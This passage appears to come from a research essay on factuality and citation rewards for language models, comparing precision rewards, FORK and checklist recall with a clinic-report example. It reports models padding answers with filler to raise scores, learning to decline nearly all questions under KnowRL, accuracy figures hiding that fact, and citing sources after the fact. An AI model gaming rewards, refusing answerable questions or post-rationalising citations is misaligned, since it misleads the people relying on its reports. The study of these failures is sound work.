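These rewards check claims against pages that the checking software finds, not against the answer's own citations, so applying the results to evidence-linked items is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the share of supported claims has the same form as factual precision, and general facts are among the easiest to source. An evidence-linked item requires the writer to find a passage for every filler claim, which adds some work but doesn't remove the incentive to add filler.

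In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) later got less encouraging results for the remedy when they retrained models with five factuality methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims, and the reward used by Chen and colleagues rose with the number of these claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do, and this answer scored 0.93 for precision.

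The relevance term can add at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse that result. The starting model's average biography had about 28 claims, 12 of them supported. An answer with those counts would score 12/29, or 0.41, for precision, and 0.51 with the relevance bonus. The irrelevant answer about garden designers would still score much higher. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the bonus can matter more when those answers are about equally accurate. This may be why it helped in the original experiment.

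The reproduction only partly tested the method, however. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as the original, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The garden designer answer came from a run without the relevance term, though a second run with the term behaved much the same. The reward hardly rose during training.

The starting model also padded its biographies. Filtering out irrelevant claims reduced its supported claims from 12.0 to 10.6 per biography, and the retrained model's from 10.1 to 9.0. The study therefore shows that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training caused it. The true amount of filler is probably lower than these figures suggest, because two of the researchers audited 300 claims and, when they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the filter's "irrelevant" labels.

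A grader can remove the incentive by deciding which claims are relevant before calculating the score. Leaving out the 15 facts about triage returns the clinic sentence's score to 4/5. Counting them in the total but giving them no credit would lower the score to 4/20, which seems too harsh for a report with some useful background. CaRR's connection test applies the same principle by giving no credit for facts that don't connect to the answer.

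Another kind of padding can raise the score even when the reward does check a report's own citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, a judge model scores each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. An uncited sentence that needs no citation also scores 1, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*. If the clinic sentence averages 0.8 over five claims, adding five transitions such as "The next section turns to costs" would raise the average to 0.9. The average should exclude transitions, since a writer can add any number of them.

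### Requiring each sentence to be necessary

Filler is also a problem when the score comes from a list of required content. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on medical questions with such lists. The standard reward was the weighted share of rubric items that an answer satisfied, so extra material did not lower the reward unless an item prohibited it. The trained model satisfied more items, but its answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the starting model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

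Their alternative reward, FORK, also measures how much of the answer is needed:

1. A judge model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and matches them to the rubric items they help to satisfy.
2. Each item has one point of credit, which its matching sentences share equally.
3. The judge sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
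4. The judge separately decides whether each sentence is factually correct.
5. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall, R, is the weighted share of rubric items satisfied. In the basic version, the reward is 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a rubric has items for the clinic's median waits, the rise in readmissions among older patients, and the two new physicians. A report covers each in one sentence, repeats the medians in another, and adds a sentence on the history of triage. All five sentences are correct. The two sentences on the medians get half a point each, the sentences on readmissions and physicians get one point each, and the one on history gets none. With a threshold of 0.75, only two of the five sentences count as necessary. Recall is 100%, but precision is 40%, so the reward is 0.57. Deleting the repetition and the history raises it to 1. The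 standard reward would be 1 for both versions of the report.

The next table shows the results on the medical test questions. The third row is for the standard reward plus two general rubric items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct.

| Reward | Rubric items satisfied | Sentences necessary and correct | Comparisons won | Length, compared with start |
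|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Standard | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Standard plus two general items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Adding a rubric line against padding barely helped. One likely reason is that a line or two among many has little effect on the total, while FORK's precision term applies to every sentence. The contrast was smaller on science questions, where the share of wins was 38.6% with the standard reward, 42.5% with the general items and 61.5% with FORK.

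Judging whether a sentence is necessary is harder than judging whether it is factual. On 40 answers, the judge's factual verdicts correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdicts of three stronger models, but its direct verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53. Sharing credit among sentences made the necessity verdicts more reliable. Ryu and colleagues could delete about 40% of all sentences, using this method to pick the unnecessary ones, with almost no loss of rubric coverage.

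"Necessary" here means necessary for the rubric. If the rubric's author had never heard of the five clinics where the rule made no difference, a sentence about them would earn no credit, even though it could change the manager's decision. FORK could therefore discourage writers from reporting unexpected contrary evidence. A grader who adopts FORK should count a sentence as necessary if it bears on the question, even when no rubric item mentions it. FORK doesn't check citations, so using it in an evidence-linked item would also need testing.

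### Avoiding claims that are hard to source

The score is the share of a report's claims that are supported, so omitting a difficult claim doesn't lower the score. If s of n claims already have support and a new claim has probability q of passing, the expected score becomes (s + q)/(n + 1). This is higher than s/n only if q is greater than s/n, so the incentive to omit uncertain claims grows with the score. If a report scores 80%, adding an important claim with a 60% chance of passing lowers its expected score.

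A true claim can be hard to source. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographical claims first against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote full biographies, precision fell by about 20 points, and the articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A writer facing the narrower check would score better by dropping many true claims.

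Refusing to answer is the extreme form of avoidance. One of the five reproduced methods, KnowRL, gives a model 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining earns more whenever p is below 2/3. In four of the training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the questions. In a fifth run, which followed the published procedure more closely, this did not happen.

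KnowRL's released model shows how a score can hide such behaviour. On 500 factual questions, its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% before training to 5.71% after, although the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The accuracy figure left out questions the model declined to answer, and the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%.

To stop avoidance, the score has to include what a good report should say. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a checklist of facts for each question. They sampled eight answers from the starting model, verified the claims against Wikipedia, and removed duplicates and unimportant facts. One part of the reward was

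recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing),

where each term counts the checklist facts that the new answer states correctly, contradicts or omits. An omission therefore lowers this part of the score as much as a contradiction does. In their experiments, rewards based on factual precision consistently reduced recall, while the full method gave the best balance between the two.

However, the checklist includes only facts that the starting model had already produced, so a difficult finding that never appeared in the eight answers can't count as missing. For an evidence-linked rubric, it is better for someone who knows the sources to list the questions a report must address. The clinic rubric could require a statement on whether the rule caused the shorter waits, and accept "the evidence doesn't settle this" if the report explains why. Without that option, a writer would have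 to either omit the question or overstate the evidence.

### Paraphrase in place of analysis

The support test also favours paraphrase over analysis. Rewording one passage is easy to support, but a conclusion drawn from several passages may not match any one of them. A good report might conclude, "The clinic's figures can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the two new physicians." The source gives the dates and the hires but not this conclusion. A strict judge could mark the sentence as unsupported, so the writer would score higher by restating the dates and the hires and leaving the manager to work out what they mean.

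This is why copied text did so much better than journalists' own highlights in the test by Rashkin and colleagues. The training experiments described above didn't measure analysis separately, so they don't show how often models omit analysis to score higher.

A better test would check each conclusion against the claims already verified, as *Thomson* does, and require the writer to name the claims it rests on. The conclusion about the two physicians would then pass, because the hires and the rule fell in the same period and the clinic published no figures that separate their effects. Exempting all reasoning from the traceability test would let that conclusion pass too, but it would also excuse "The rule therefore works".

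This change removes the penalty for analysis but doesn't reward it. Rewarding it requires separate rubric items on comparison and reasoning, such as whether the report weighs the other explanations for the shorter waits. These items should count for enough that a report made only of accurate paraphrases can't get a high mark.

### Citations found after the claim

A writer can also settle on a claim first and look for a source afterwards. The support test can't detect this because it only compares the finished claim with the passage.

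Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that supports this, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. Systems that write an answer and add citations in a separate step always work this way, though their citations may still be correct.

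To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a model designed to answer with citations, real user queries. They took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, added them to a different document, and asked again. If the model then cited the altered document, it had probably been matching words instead of citing the document it had used. This happened in 57% of cases when the altered document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. Both figures come from one model and cover only cases in which it made the same statement again.

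In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls. In one case, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the original passage was still available.

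The controls showed why a raw count of citations can mislead. In one version of the test, the researchers added words to passages that the model was already citing for other sentences. The model cited those passages for any sentence in 79% to 90% of cases with the added words, and in 100% without them. For their main measure, the researchers used passages the model hadn't cited and counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. The model followed the added words in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set that used other web pages.

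The study also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct final answers. None showed a detectable improvement in how faithfully it cited sources. One, R-Search, did slightly worse on the web pages, at 5.9% compared with 2.9%, and showed no significant difference on the other sets. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, whereas they normally search for themselves. Within those limits, the result is what one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the citations.

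Rewarding citations could make reports less reliable if nobody opens the sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that training on people's preferences encourages models to invent references, because an invented reference looks as convincing as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it. Checking that each source exists would catch invented references, but a model could still write a claim first and then find a real source to cite for it.

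Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as a penalty during training. The software would add words from the model's answer to an uncited passage, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. This needs access to the model, so someone grading a finished report can't use it. A log of the pages an agent opened before writing is easier to obtain, but it shows only that the agent could have used a source, not that it did.

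The order may not matter to a reader who only needs the claim to be supported. A passage stating that the clinic's median wait fell from 50 to 35 minutes is equally good evidence whether the writer found it before or after making the claim. People often look up a reference for something they already know. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent interpretation of the test results. The added words were in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it.

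The order matters more when the writer searches only for passages that agree. Suppose 80% of a model's remembered claims are true, and it can find an apparently supporting passage for 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. If it keeps only the claims with a passage, about 90% of them will be true (0.76/0.84). But if it can find a passage for 90% of the false claims, only 81% of the claims it keeps will be true (0.76/0.94), so requiring citations will barely have improved accuracy. Searching this way also encourages selective quotation, because the writer has a reason to stop at the first convenient sentence. A writer who reads the sources first is more likely to notice the two physicians before deciding that the rule worked.

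An evidence-linked item can reasonably leave out whether the writer found the source before or after writing the claim, provided a grader checks the whole passage and its context. That check may not be enough for a causal claim, since the newspaper article in the opening table would pass it. An independent search for contrary evidence is more useful for such a claim than proof of when the writer found the article, because the search could turn up the two new physicians either way.
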